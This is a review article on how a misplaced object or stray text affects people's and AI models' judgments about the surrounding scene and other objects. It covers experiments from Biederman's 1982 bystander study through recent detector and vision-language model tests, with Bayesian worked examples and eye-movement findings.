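# How out-of-place objects and text affect other judgments in people and AI systems

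## What counts as out of place, and what it means for the effect to spread

An *anomaly* is any object or piece of text that does not fit its surroundings. A stock example in vision research is a fire hydrant in a kitchen. Psychologists have shown people pictures like this since the 1970s to learn how the brain makes sense of a scene, often from a single glance. Computer scientists now run related tests on AI systems, pasting odd objects into photographs or adding a stray sentence to a written question to see how this affects the answers.

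Viewers may find the hydrant itself harder to recognise. The hydrant may also make it harder for them to recognise objects that are where they should be, such as the mug and the stove, or to tell that the room is a kitchen. Only these last two effects are *spread*, which means that an anomaly has changed a judgment about the *setting* (the kind of place a picture shows) or about a *bystander* (an object or question with nothing wrong with it).

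The word "bystander" goes back to the psychologist Irving Biederman. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, asked whether a sofa floating in a street would make an "innocent bystander", such as an ordinary hydrant on the sidewalk, harder to see. Their viewers missed misplaced objects more often but did no worse on the bystanders. Whether an anomaly is hard to see and whether it makes other things harder to see are therefore separate questions.

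### Five relations, and two meanings of "syntactic"

An object can be out of place in several ways. Biederman and colleagues listed five relations that normally hold between an object and its setting, and used a hydrant to show how each can be violated.

| Relation | What normally holds | The hydrant in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Objects rest on a surface | It floats in the air |
| Interposition | A solid object hides what is behind it | The building behind it shows through |
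| Probability | Objects turn up in some settings and not in others | It stands in a kitchen |
| Position | An object that belongs in a setting has its usual places there | It sits on top of a mailbox in a street |
| Size | Objects have familiar sizes relative to one another | It is larger than a building |

They thought five might be enough and invited proposals for a sixth. The most popular proposal was turning the object upside down, but they rejected it because rotation changes the object's features, not its relation to the setting.

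They called support and interposition syntactic, by analogy with grammar, because a viewer could in principle notice a violation, such as a shape floating with nothing under it, without knowing what the object is. They called probability, position and size semantic, because a viewer has to know that the object is a hydrant before its place on a mailbox looks wrong. They admitted that the distinction is not clear-cut. Birds and balloons float without breaking any rule, so even a violation of support depends on what the object is.

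A later group of researchers, around the psychologist Melissa Võ, distinguishes semantics from syntax differently. Võ (2026), in *Scene Perception*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Biederman's paper, describes a "scene grammar", a set of internalised rules about which objects tend to be where. Semantics here concerns whether an object suits the scene at all, and syntax concerns whether it is where it should be. Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *Differential Electrophysiological Signatures of Semantic and Syntactic Scene Processing*, also separated mild misplacements from extreme ones, such as a beer bottle hovering in the air, and recorded different brain responses to the two.

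The hydrant in the kitchen is a semantic violation on either account, and the floating hydrant is a syntactic one. The accounts differ on the hydrant on the mailbox, which is semantic for Biederman and a mild syntactic violation for Võ. Many recent examples are of this disputed kind. Bahn, Türk and colleagues (2025), in *Processing of Scene-Grammar Inconsistencies in Children with Developmental Language Disorder*, give a cake in the dishwasher as a syntactic violation and a bike helmet in the oven as a semantic one. Draschkow and Võ (2017), in *Scene grammar shapes the way we interact with objects*, use a toilet brush next to the toothpaste. Biederman would have counted both the cake and the brush as semantic. Tachmatzidou and Vatakis (2023), in *Attention and schema violations of real world scenes differentially modulate time perception*, point out the two usages and use pictures that are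 classified the same way under both, a cup in a bathroom and a cup floating in a kitchen. Readers need to check the pictures before comparing findings about "syntactic violations" across papers.

Oddness also comes in degrees. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, put a number on one of the five relations, probability. They ran an object-finding program over about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of place and computed, for each object *o* and place *p*, a score known as normalised pointwise mutual information:

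NPMI(o, p) = [log P(o, p) − log(P(o) P(p))] / [−log P(o, p)]

Here P(o, p) is how often the object and the place occur together, and P(o) and P(p) are how often each occurs at all. The score runs from −1 (never together) through 0 (together as often as expected by chance) to +1 (always together). Pizza scores +0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with the inside of a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden. The score does not measure whether a pizza is floating above its table. It does show that whether something is an anomaly depends on the setting. Some settings are permissive, and Biederman and colleagues mention junkyards and shop windows, where objects routinely break several of the relations.

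### How one part of the input reaches another

The effect can spread only if the hydrant changes how a viewer or a machine processes the mug. In AI systems, the design shows how this can happen.

An *object detector* is a vision model that draws boxes around objects in an image and names them. Many detectors rely on convolutional networks, which describe each spot using the spots near it, so influence travels mostly between neighbours. Later designs removed that limit. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) turned the picture into a grid of features and added layers of self-attention, which updates every cell of the grid with information from all the others. A fixed number of slots, called object queries, then exchange information before each outputs a box or "no object". A hydrant in one corner can therefore alter both the description of the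 cell that holds the mug and the output of the slot that would have reported the mug. The designers intended this sharing of information, which lets the model avoid reporting one object twice, and they thought it was probably the reason for their gains on large objects. In *Context in object detection*, Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) illustrate the benefit with a blurry keyboard, which is hard to identify alone but easy to identify in front of a monitor with a mouse beside it.

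A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a common design. An image encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, a "projector" converts these into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the picture and question as a single sequence. The hydrant can affect how the model represents the mug at either stage. Inside the encoder, patches exchange information, though not always across the whole picture. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes systems that cut a large image into tiles and encode each one separately, so a hydrant in one tile cannot affect a mug in another until the language model combines them. Inside the language model, each element draws only on the elements before it. The question comes after the picture, so its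 words can draw on both the hydrant and the mug. Combining information in this way can help a model recognize objects. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig asked the model InternVL3.5 to name an object, and it was right 91% of the time with the whole scene in view and 76% of the time with the object alone on grey.

A *language model* works in the same way on text alone. It contains many *attention heads*, units that copy information from some positions in the input to others, and it ends by giving every possible next word a score. This copying lets the model connect "she" to a name three sentences back and use facts from the prompt that it never learned. The heads can also copy from irrelevant text. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that a model asked where Greece is located gives the word "yellow" a higher score if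 the prompt also says that bananas are yellow. Adding a single random word to the prompt likewise raises that word's score. With irrelevant or random additions, the correct answer's score fell slightly in all the models but one, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

Context does not always help, even when nothing is out of place. The second model that Vilas and colleagues tested, LLaVA 1.5, named objects better without their background (71%) than with it (62%). *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that when an object clashes with the scene, the scene stops helping several vision-language models and distracts them instead. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov and colleagues moved single objects onto new natural backgrounds, and five current detectors missed between 90% and 227% more of them than in the original photographs. Detection was best on backgrounds that went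 with the object about as often as chance, and got worse as the pairing became either more or less typical. The researchers suggest that a very typical background raises precise expectations about lighting, scale and arrangement, which the transplanted object fails to meet. That explanation is plausible for composites but less obviously right for untouched photographs, where the lighting is real and the researchers still found a weaker version of the same pattern.

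### When spread is the right answer

Some spread is reasonable, because the hydrant is evidence about the setting and the setting is evidence about the mug. People use both links. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* describes objects that nobody can recognise in isolation but that are easy to recognise in their scene. *Objects sharpen visual scene representations* reports the reverse, that an object helps the brain to classify a degraded scene. Models can also infer a scene from an object. Given one object on a grey background and eight settings to choose from, the two models of Vilas and colleagues picked the right setting 59% and 53% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They did better the more exclusively an object belonged to one setting, and hydrants are found mostly on streets.

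Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much spread an ideal observer would display. Suppose the picture shows either a kitchen or a street, and the viewer is 95% sure of a kitchen. A mug is present in 90% of kitchens and 20% of streets. Before examining the mug itself, the viewer should put its probability at

P(mug) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865.

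Now the viewer notices a hydrant, and hydrants are 20 times as common in streets as in kitchens. The odds on a kitchen were 19 to 1. They fall to 19 to 20, which makes P(kitchen) about 0.49. If mugs and hydrants have no connection beyond the setting, then

P(mug) = 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.51 × 0.2 ≈ 0.54.

The mug has not changed, and the viewer is right to be much less confident that it is there.

The hydrant matters less when the viewer can see the mug clearly. Suppose that in a clear view, the shape on the counter is 100 times as likely to appear if a mug is there as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by 100 gives a final probability of 0.998 without the hydrant and 0.992 with it. If the view is blurred and the shape is only twice as likely to appear if a mug is there, the probabilities are about 0.93 and 0.70. An ideal observer therefore becomes noticeably less confident about blurred bystanders,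 while its confidence about clear ones hardly changes.

A clear view of the room has a similar effect. If a viewer starts out 99.99% sure that the room is a kitchen, the hydrant should lower their probability for the mug, before they look at it closely, only from 0.900 to 0.899. The hydrant can also raise probabilities. If bicycles appear in 2% of kitchens and half of all streets, the hydrant in the original example raises the probability of a bicycle from about 4% to about 27%, so spread can also include seeing objects that are not there.

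The hydrant divides the odds on the mug by the same factor, about 5.4, whether the mug is clear or blurred. A researcher who counts right and wrong answers would see almost no effect on the clear mug, while one who records the odds, or their logarithm, would see the full shift. Studies of language models often use the finer kind of measure. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines distraction as the change, in either direction, in the log-probability of a response when a sentence is added to the prompt. An effect measured this way may be real without ever changing an answer.

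This reasoning is correct only if the hydrant got into the picture in the ordinary way, as the 20 to 1 ratio assumes. If an experimenter pastes hydrants into kitchens and streets alike, they are no longer evidence about the setting, and a viewer who knew this should ignore them. Viewers usually lack this information, as do models trained mostly on ordinary photographs, so spread in such an experiment does not by itself indicate a defect. Leaving a plainly visible mug out of the answer does look like a defect, because no reasonable assumption about hydrants would justify it.

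An *adversarial input* is one that someone has designed or searched for to make a model err. It need not look odd. Zlotnikov and colleagues cite work by Saha and colleagues (2020) in which changes to the background alone suppressed detections. A hydrant is also not adversarial just because it is strange. The difference matters for reading results, because a person who tries a thousand hydrants and reports the most damaging one has measured how bad the effect can get, but not how often an ordinary hydrant does harm.

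### The comparisons a study needs

To find out whether an anomaly affects a bystander, a researcher needs the same scene without the added object. If the researcher compares a kitchen that has a hydrant with a different kitchen that has none, the mugs may also differ in size, blur or position. *ContextShift* keeps the object the same while changing its surroundings, and tests different ways of blending the two to check that the edges of the cut-out did not cause the effect. But its backgrounds contain no detectable objects, so the experiment can measure only the effect on the transplanted object, not any effect on a bystander.

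Comparing the scene with and without the hydrant is not enough either, because adding any object to a picture has effects. It adds clutter, draws the eye and, in a composite, leaves artificial edges. A study therefore also needs the same scene with a fitting object, such as a toaster, matched to the hydrant in size and place. The toaster is a *distractor*, meaning added material with no bearing on the task, but it is not an anomaly. Suppose a detector finds the mug in 90 of 100 unaltered kitchens, in 84 when a toaster is added and in 80 when a hydrant is added. The detector misses ten more mugs with the hydrant and six more with the toaster, so only four of the ten are due to the hydrant being out of place. Without the toaster, a researcher would have attributed all ten to the hydrant's oddness. *Llama See, Llama Do* makes a similar comparison with text, using related, irrelevant and random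 additions.

Total accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, as when the hydrant turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. Each of these ten changes is a *flip*, a change in the answer to one item when irrelevant material is added, and finding flips requires comparing answers item by item. Human viewers may also be guessing, and *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* describes this as a standing criticism of the early experiments. Someone who has decided that the picture shows a street may say "no mug" even though they see the counter just as well. Trials in which the mug is absent help to separate a change in viewers' willingness to say "mug" from a change in how well they see it.

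Finally, the odd object must not cover the other objects in the scene or anything that identifies the room. If an elephant pasted into a photograph of a living room hides half the sofa, a detector may miss the sofa because it is partly hidden rather than because the elephant is out of place. The researcher therefore needs a version in which the odd object stands against bare wall or floor. A hydrant in front of the stove hides some of the evidence that the room is a kitchen, but so would a toaster of the same size in the same spot.

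## Glimpse experiments: does one misplaced object impair the rest of the scene?

To test what people see at a glance, psychologists show a picture for a fraction of a second, then cover it with a mask, a jumble of lines or picture fragments, to prevent a further look. The eye usually rests on one spot for about 300 milliseconds (ms), so a viewer given 150 ms has time for only one look. Using this method, Biederman and colleagues found that a misplaced object did not impair perception of the other objects in the scene. Later researchers used photographs and found that a misplaced object made the setting harder to name. Both findings may well be right, because the experiments differed in the pictures, the size of the misplaced object, the question and the way viewers answered.

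### The bystander experiment

Biederman's group showed 247 slides to each of 96 college students. They made the slides from line drawings, laying one or two clear sheets, each showing one of 42 objects, over one of 17 backgrounds, such as a kitchen, a farm or a street. In 205 of the slides, an object violated one to three of the five relations. The other 42 slides had no violations.

On each trial the student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and pressed a switch. The scene appeared for 150 ms, followed by a mask with a dot on it. The dot marked a spot where an object had been, and the student had to say whether it was the named object. The right answer was "yes" half the time.

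In slides with a violation, the dot could mark either the misplaced object or a normal one. When the enormous sofa floated over the street, some students had to judge the sofa and others the hydrant below it. A trial with the same hydrant but no sofa would have been an ordinary one.

Students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal slides and 45.0% of the misplaced ones. False alarms (saying "yes" to an object that was not there) also rose, by 2.7 percentage points, so the students were not simply saying "no" whenever something looked wrong. A measure called d′ combines both kinds of error and is zero for someone who cannot tell present from absent. It fell from 1.62 for normal objects to 1.14 for objects that broke one relation, 0.78 for two and 0.54 for three. For bystanders, neither misses nor false alarms changed.

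Biederman and colleagues plotted the bystander figures but gave no statistical test or margin of error for this null result. Their design implies that 24 students judged a bystander that was present in each of the 205 slides, which makes about 4,900 trials. A loss near the 20 points found for misplaced objects would have been obvious, but a loss of two or three points could have gone unnoticed because some slides were much harder than others. The comparison also lacked a fitting extra object in place of the sofa. That matters less than usual because the extra object added both clutter and oddness, and the two together did no visible harm.

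A second experiment makes it unlikely that the students were unaffected because they never noticed anything odd. The researchers told 48 people in advance which object to judge and where it would be, showed the scene for 150 ms, and asked whether the object was normal or in violation. People caught 88% of the violations and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the normal objects. A glimpse that short is enough to notice that a hydrant is on top of a mailbox, at least for someone who knows where to look.

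### What the result implies about scene schemas

Biederman and colleagues studied the bystanders mainly to explain why people miss misplaced objects. They considered two explanations, both involving a schema, or frame, which is a viewer's stored knowledge of what a kind of place contains and how its parts go together. The floating sofa might stop viewers from recognising the street, leaving them with no schema to help them see anything in it. Or viewers might recognise the street at once, and their street schema might make the sofa harder to see. Under the first explanation, the hydrant should have been harder to see as well. It was not, so the researchers concluded that viewers had formed a proper schema and that this schema made the sofa harder to see.

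This argument also assumes that a schema helps people see the objects that belong in it. The researchers had little evidence for that. They cite a conference paper by Klatsky and others, which found only a slight advantage for objects in a normal scene over objects shown alone, and only when neighbouring lines did not obscure the object. If a schema helps so little, people would have seen the hydrant almost as well even if the sofa had destroyed the schema. The bystander result is therefore better evidence that people could still see the hydrant than that they had recognised the street.

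In earlier experiments, from 1972 and 1974, Biederman cut pictures of scenes into six pieces and rearranged all but the piece containing the target, and people then had more trouble identifying the target. In 1982, Biederman and his colleagues guessed why a jumbled scene does harm when a single floating sofa does not. They suggested that viewers might make sense of one misplaced object through a kind of visual metaphor, such as seeing the sofa as an airship, and nicknamed theirs the "Goodyear sofa". When enough objects are out of place, the metaphor fails, the picture stops being a scene, and judgments of the correctly placed objects may get worse. The researchers said they were testing this idea.

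### The response-bias objection

In 1998 Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson disputed the other half of the 1982 findings, that misplaced objects are themselves harder to see. *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) explains their objection. People who have just read the word "sofa" and then glimpse a living room are inclined to say "yes" whether or not they saw a sofa. Biederman's group knew that false alarms were more common when the name suited the scene, but they averaged all the false alarms when they calculated d′.

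Invented numbers show how this could mislead. Suppose viewers see fitting and unfitting objects equally well but say "yes" more readily when the name suits the place. With fitting names they say "yes" on 75% of the trials where the object is present and 25% of those where it is absent. With unfitting names the figures are 60% and 14%. The formula is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It gives 1.35 for the fitting objects and 1.33 for the unfitting ones, which is practically no difference. If the researcher instead averages the false alarms to 19.5% and uses that figure for both, the results become 1.53 and 1.11, and viewers seem to see the unfitting objects much less well.

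Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment and got the original effect when they averaged the false alarms, but not when they kept them separate. They then stopped naming the object in advance. Instead, viewers saw the scene and then chose between two objects. Either both objects suited the setting or neither did, so knowing the setting didn't help viewers choose. Again, viewers did equally well with fitting and unfitting objects. Hollingworth and Henderson concluded that people identify objects without using what they know about the scene, a view called functional isolation.

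The objection explains some of Biederman's results better than others. The word "hydrant" suits a street even if the hydrant is on top of a mailbox, so the name alone gives viewers no reason to say "no". Yet after Biederman and colleagues corrected for size, camouflage and distance from the centre, d′ was 1.70 for normal objects, 1.24 for floating ones, 1.05 for those in the wrong position and 0.61 for those of the wrong size. Objects that did not belong in the setting, which the objection fits best, scored 1.42. The dot may explain some of the other low scores, since a dot on the sidewalk makes "hydrant" a better guess than a dot above a mailbox. Hollingworth and Henderson also corrected for the help that the dot gave.

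The objection barely applies to bystanders. A hydrant on the sidewalk suits the street, and the dot appears in the same sensible place, whether or not there is a sofa overhead, so any bias toward "yes" should be about the same in both cases. Someone who doubts that Biederman's misplaced objects were harder to see can still accept that the bystanders were no harder to see.

Mudrik's *Processing Visual Context Violations* describes functional isolation and two rival theories. In the perceptual schema account, a coarse impression of the scene activates a schema, which directs attention to the features of expected objects. In the matching account, the schema lowers the amount of evidence a viewer needs to accept an expected object, without affecting the analysis of the image. In functional isolation, context has an effect only after the viewer has identified the object.

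The bystander result fits all three accounts, so it cannot distinguish between them. If the coarse layout of a kitchen activates the kitchen schema before the viewer recognises the hydrant, the hydrant comes too late to impair recognition of the mug. If objects are identified in isolation, the hydrant could not impair it at all. Finding that the hydrant affected how well viewers named the kitchen would be more informative, because none of the three accounts obviously predicts that.

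### Naming the setting

Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter looked for such an effect in 2004, in experiments that also form a chapter of Davenport's thesis. They pasted one large object into the foreground of each of 28 colour photographs. For example, they put a priest in a church and a football player on a football field, then swapped the two to make the out-of-place versions. Viewers saw each picture for 80 ms, followed by a mask, and typed what they had seen. They received no names beforehand and no answer choices afterwards, and never saw the same object or background twice. Twelve people named the object, another twelve named the setting, and a third group named objects and settings shown separately.

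| What viewers named | Shown separately | Fitting combination | Unfitting combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 91% | 82% | 68% |
| The setting | 68% | 70% | 54% |

Viewers named the settings about equally well with a fitting object and with no object, but 14 to 16 points less well with an unfitting one. The unfitting object therefore seems to have made the settings harder to name, rather than the fitting object making them easier. This is spread from an anomaly to a judgment about the setting. The effect persisted when another twelve people had to report both the object and the setting, a harder task in which they named only 46% of the settings overall. Davenport found it again with 40 new settings and sixteen new viewers, who named 72% of the settings with fitting objects and 50% with unfitting ones. Whether there were one or two objects in the foreground made no difference.

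When an object didn't fit the scene, viewers rarely named the place where the object belonged. They did so on 6 of the 168 unfitting trials, out of about 77 on which they failed to name the setting. More often they left the answer blank, typed something vague such as "indoors", or named a place that looked similar, such as an ice rink for a car racetrack. Someone who notices a sofa and little else might type "living room", which would be right in the fitting picture and wrong in the other. To account for such guesses, the researchers subtracted one correct answer from the fitting trials for each of the 6 cases.

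This result doesn't quite fit Bayes' rule. If viewers were treating the sofa as evidence about the setting, their mistakes should lean toward living rooms. Gagne and MacEvoy (2014), in *Do Simultaneously Viewed Objects Influence Scene Recognition Individually or as Groups?*, found a stronger lean toward the setting the objects suggested, though still in a minority of errors. They showed twenty students a pair of objects for 80 ms, a mask for 80 ms, and then a photograph of a scene for 80 ms, and asked them to name the scene. The objects were gone by the time the scene appeared, so they could not have hidden any part of it.

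Students recognised scenes less well after an unfitting pair than after a fitting one, and a fitting pair helped no more than a scrambled image did. Davenport and Potter had found the same asymmetry. In 28% of the errors after unfitting pairs, students named a place where one or both of the objects belonged. Random guessing among the 48 places would have produced 2 to 4%, so the objects did bias answers toward their usual settings, though this doesn't explain the other 72% of errors.

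Some of the unfitting pairs belonged together, such as two beach objects shown before a gym, and others did not, such as a beach ball and a shopping cart. Both kinds impaired recognition about equally. The counts imply errors on roughly 17% of trials after related pairs and 21% after unrelated ones, which is not a significant difference. But related pairs drew more of the errors toward their own setting, 37% compared with 21% for unrelated pairs. A second experiment, with only four kinds of place and four possible answers, again found nearly equal accuracy, at 54.3% and 54.6%. The difference in the errors was weaker there and not statistically significant. Gagne and MacEvoy suggest that objects interfere with scene recognition through one process and inform it through another. If so, the Bayesian calculation describes how objects inform a viewer but leaves out most of the impairment.

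### Objects with an odd companion

Davenport's thesis contains an experiment closer to Biederman's question, because viewers had to name a second object rather than a background such as the church behind the football player. Sixteen viewers saw photographs with two foreground objects for 80 ms and tried to name both. In some photographs the objects came from the same setting, such as a pig and a tractor. In others they came from different settings, such as a tractor and an igloo on a farm. Viewers named 65% of the objects with a related companion and 58% of those with an unrelated one.

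People found an object harder to name beside one it did not go with, such as a tractor beside an igloo. Davenport found no sign that this effect depended on whether the object suited the background. A pig in the Arctic, for instance, was on average easier to name beside a tractor, which is just as misplaced there, than beside something Arctic. If the companion's being out of place caused the difficulty, the pig should have been harder to name beside the tractor. Among pairs that raters judged to be closely associated, such as a doctor and a nurse, the gap was 13 points, and among more loosely associated pairs it was too small to tell from chance.

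The experiment also didn't include a neutral second object, one that would fit equally well on the farm and in the Arctic, so we can't tell whether the igloo made the tractor harder to name or the pig made it easier. The pictures with a single object don't settle this, because viewers then had only one thing to report. The seven-point difference is therefore good evidence that one object affects how well people name another in a glimpse, but weak evidence that an out-of-place object makes the other harder to name.

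In 1989, Boyce, Pollatsek and Rayner tested the effects of the background and the other objects separately, using line drawings and Biederman's method of naming a target in advance. Davenport reports that viewers detected the target more easily when it suited the background, and that it made no difference whether the other objects suited the background too. This is close to a second null result for bystanders. It also counts somewhat against Biederman's guess that viewers would detect bystanders less well once enough of a scene was out of place, although these drawings kept the background intact and a jumbled picture does not. Davenport thinks the sparse drawings may have been too hard to make out, and the task too insensitive, to show an effect of one object on another. That is possible, but the same drawings and task did show an effect of the background.

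Based on the photograph experiments, Davenport proposed an interactive account of scene perception, in which viewers identify the objects and the setting together and each constrains the other. Viewers then need more visual evidence to recognize a buffalo in a bowling alley than a buffalo on the plains, and more to recognize the bowling alley when the buffalo is in it. This account explains why a misplaced object makes the setting harder to recognize. It also suggests that other objects in the scene should become at least somewhat harder to recognize, but neither Biederman nor Boyce found this.

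### Why the experiments disagree

One obvious possible explanation is the move from line drawings to colour photographs. A priest's robes may match the colours of a church, and a sandcastle certainly matches a beach, so some of the advantage of fitting combinations could come from colour and texture. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013) tested this for object naming in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*. With Davenport and Potter's pictures, twelve people answering in Italian named 77.4% of the fitting objects and 56.0% of the unfitting ones. The researchers then made new grey pictures in which they swapped objects of similar shape, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp. The gap shrank but remained, at 63.0% against 49.7%. Colour is therefore not essential to the advantage, though a grey photograph still contains much more detail than a line drawing. The researchers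 did not ask anyone to name the settings, so the harm that an unfitting object does to recognition of its background has not been tested in the same way.

Another possible explanation is repetition. Hollingworth and Henderson showed the same objects and scenes many times, which Davenport argues could have worn the effect away. Some newer evidence supports this idea. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, showed people a scene, flashed an object in it, and asked them to adjust a picture of the object to match its state, such as how far open a laptop was. In one experiment that repeated objects, the type of scene had no clear overall effect on the size of people's errors, but it did have an effect in the first block of trials. It also had an effect in a new experiment that showed each object only once.

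Across the 116 people in the combined data, errors were about 9% larger with an unfitting scene than with a control background of two overlaid scenes. Errors were no smaller with a fitting scene than with the control. The effect was real but tiny, with the type of scene accounting for about 0.2% of the variation in people's errors. Markov and Võ measured only judgments of the mismatched object, so their experiments do not show whether people also judge other objects in the scene less precisely.

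Repetition probably does not explain Biederman's bystander result. Each of the 17 backgrounds was shown about fifteen times, so students might have learned to recognise a street even with an object floating above it. But Biederman and colleagues reported that their main results were also visible when they counted only the first appearance of each object and background.

Davenport points out that when viewers choose between two answers, they can use the options to work out what they saw. A person who saw only a bird-like shape can correctly choose "chicken" over "pig", which may well hide an effect of the scene. Free report can instead exaggerate that effect, since a viewer who saw a bird-like shape on a farm may type "chicken" because of the farm. Davenport and Potter subtracted wrong guesses, which corrects for guessing by people who saw no object but not by people who saw part of one.

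Davenport tried to rule out such reasoning by showing the object and the background separately, half a second apart, since a viewer who reasons from clues should still be able to combine them. The effect disappeared. Viewers named 64% of the objects when the background fit and 63% when it didn't, compared with 65% and 57% when the object was inside the scene. This supports the view that the scene changes perception itself, but viewers only had to report the object and could easily have ignored a background shown in its own picture. The effect inside the scene was also unreliable, since it appeared when the scene came first in the trial but not when a picture of coloured noise preceded it.

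The studies differ much more in the size of the misplaced object than in any of these respects. A box around the average target in Biederman's slides would fill about 2% of the picture. In Davenport and Potter's photographs, going by the measurements of Munneke and colleagues, it would fill about 30%. A sofa of that size on a savannah leaves less of the savannah to recognise. The experimenters swapped objects between scenes, so fitting objects were just as large on the whole, and size alone did not lower the scores. But a viewer can hardly avoid processing an object that large, and may have little time left in 80 ms for a background that does not go with it. Biederman's viewers had nearly twice as long and a much smaller misplaced object to process.

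If size is the explanation, a small hydrant in a kitchen should not affect how well viewers recognize the kitchen or the mug, while a huge one should make the kitchen hard to name and perhaps the mug hard to find. A direct test would compare the same misplaced object at several sizes with fitting objects of the same sizes, and ask some viewers about the setting and others about another object in the scene. Biederman covered part of this design by asking about other objects in scenes with small anomalies, and Davenport and Potter covered another part by asking about settings with large ones.

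Even a firm null result for bystanders would apply only to a single glance. Biederman's group chose 150 ms so that viewers could not move their eyes, so they could not keep looking at the floating sofa and neglect the hydrant. In a 1979 study by Alinda Friedman, people who had time to look around remembered an improbable object well and the other objects in the picture less well. Biederman and colleagues did not think this contradicted their own result. They argued that an improbable object is hard to spot at first but becomes the most interesting thing in the scene once people have spotted it.

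## Eye-movement and brain recordings

When people look at a picture for several seconds, an odd object can affect a bystander by taking up viewing time, an effect that a 150 ms glimpse rules out. Vision is sharp only in the centre of the visual field, about two degrees across, so people point their eyes at a new spot about three times a second (Williams and Castelhano, 2019, *The Changing Landscape*). Each pause is called a fixation and each jump a saccade. Someone who spends longer looking at the hydrant in the kitchen has less time for the mug.

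An eye tracker records where a viewer looks and for how long. It does not record whether the viewer recognised the mug, and people can attend to things without looking directly at them. Scalp electrodes record the brain's electrical activity with precise timing. If the signals for a hydrant and a toaster differ after 300 ms, the brain has registered a difference by then. But a stronger response to the hydrant could accompany a worse judgment about the mug or no change at all. Both methods can suggest how the hydrant might affect judgments about the mug, but showing that it does requires testing those judgments directly.

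### Odd objects hold the gaze

In *Does gravity matter?*, Võ and Henderson (2009) made four versions of each of 20 computer-rendered scenes. In a kitchen scene, for example, either a pot or a printer stood on the stove or hovered above it. The printer was a semantic violation, and hovering was an extreme syntactic violation. No version showed an object that belonged in the scene resting in the wrong place. Twenty-four students looked at each scene for 15 seconds, expecting a memory test.

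The students spent 1,887 ms in total looking at objects that did not belong in the scene and 1,633 ms at objects that did. Floating made a bigger difference, with 2,030 ms for floating objects and 1,489 ms for resting ones. The two effects were not additive, at least on the first visit to the object. Students looked longer at a printer than at a pot when it stood on the stove, but not when it floated. Võ and Henderson suggest that floating had the stronger effect because people sometimes come across misplaced objects but almost never see one float.

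An unfitting object left about 2% less time for looking at the rest of the scene, and a floating one about 4%. In a kitchen, that loss is spread across many other objects, so it is unlikely to make much difference to any of them. It could matter more to someone with only a second to look.

A long look at an out-of-place hydrant might mean that the viewer is committing it to memory, not struggling to recognise it. Psychologists usually explain these longer looks as extra work, either to recognise the object or to make sense of its being there. But in *Fixation duration on natural scenes is explained by memory encoding*, Sulewski, Amme and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of five people viewing 4,080 ordinary scenes. Fixations were longer on parts that a computer model predicted would be memorable, and shorter on parts that were hard for a model to classify.

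The researchers did not plant any anomalies, though, and they were explaining how long a single fixation lasts. In Võ and Henderson's experiment, dividing the total time by the number of fixations gives about 305 ms per fixation for both fitting and unfitting objects. The students looked at the printer longer because they fixated it more often, so a theory of how long each fixation lasts may not explain the difference.

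### Do odd objects also attract the gaze?

In 1978, Geoffrey Loftus and Norman Mackworth reported that out-of-place objects draw the eye. They showed viewers simple line drawings for four seconds each, such as a farmyard containing either a tractor or an octopus. Viewers looked at the octopus sooner and for longer than the tractor, and their eyes often jumped to it from more than seven degrees away. If people can pick out an out-of-place object that far from the centre of their gaze, they will look at other objects later, and may not look at them at all when time is short.

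Later experiments did not find this immediate attraction. In *The Effects of Semantic Consistency on Eye Movements During Complex Scene Viewing*, Henderson and two colleagues (1999) used more cluttered drawings and found that the meaning of distant objects did not guide the first saccade. Viewers did look at unfitting objects longer and more often once they had reached them. Võ and Henderson found the same pattern. The first saccade landed on an unfitting object in 7.0% of trials and on a fitting one in 11.7%, and viewers took about eleven fixations to reach unfitting objects and about ten to reach fitting ones. Neither difference was significant. In case the students had no reason to hurry, the researchers asked another 24 to find the object as fast as they could, but oddness did not speed up the search.

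A third study found an intermediate result. Coco, Nuthmann and Dimigen (2020), in *Fixation-related Brain Potentials during Semantic Integration of Object–Scene Information*, tested 24 people on 192 photographs of rooms. Before taking each picture, the experimenters had placed an object in the room that either fit, such as toothpaste in a bathroom, or didn't, such as a flashlight. The first saccade was no more likely to land on an unfitting object than on a fitting one, but viewers reached the unfitting objects about a quarter of a second sooner. They took about 1.8 seconds on average to reach the object.

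*Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements, but not in the way predicted* (Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2022) found that twenty people who looked freely at each photograph for seven seconds fixated unfitting objects more than fitting ones. Extra fixations do not show whether the eyes got there sooner, so this result fits either side of the dispute. The pictures came from SCEGRAM, a set of photographs of 62 indoor scenes that researchers have since used to test AI models too. The photographers took each scene with a fitting object and with an unfitting one, and placed each object in its usual spot, in an unlikely spot and in mid-air, hung from a transparent cord. They also swapped objects between scenes, so a cup that is odd in the bathroom is ordinary in the kitchen. The set also includes each scene without the object, so it allows both comparisons that a study of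 spread needs.

Võ and Henderson attribute much of the disagreement to the pictures. The 1978 drawings were sparse, and the octopus may have been more eye-catching than the tractor. Some later researchers who found that people looked early at out-of-place objects had pasted those objects into photographs, leaving shadows that revealed the editing. These flaws can't explain the result of Coco and colleagues, who edited no photographs and matched the objects for size, conspicuousness and distance from the centre.

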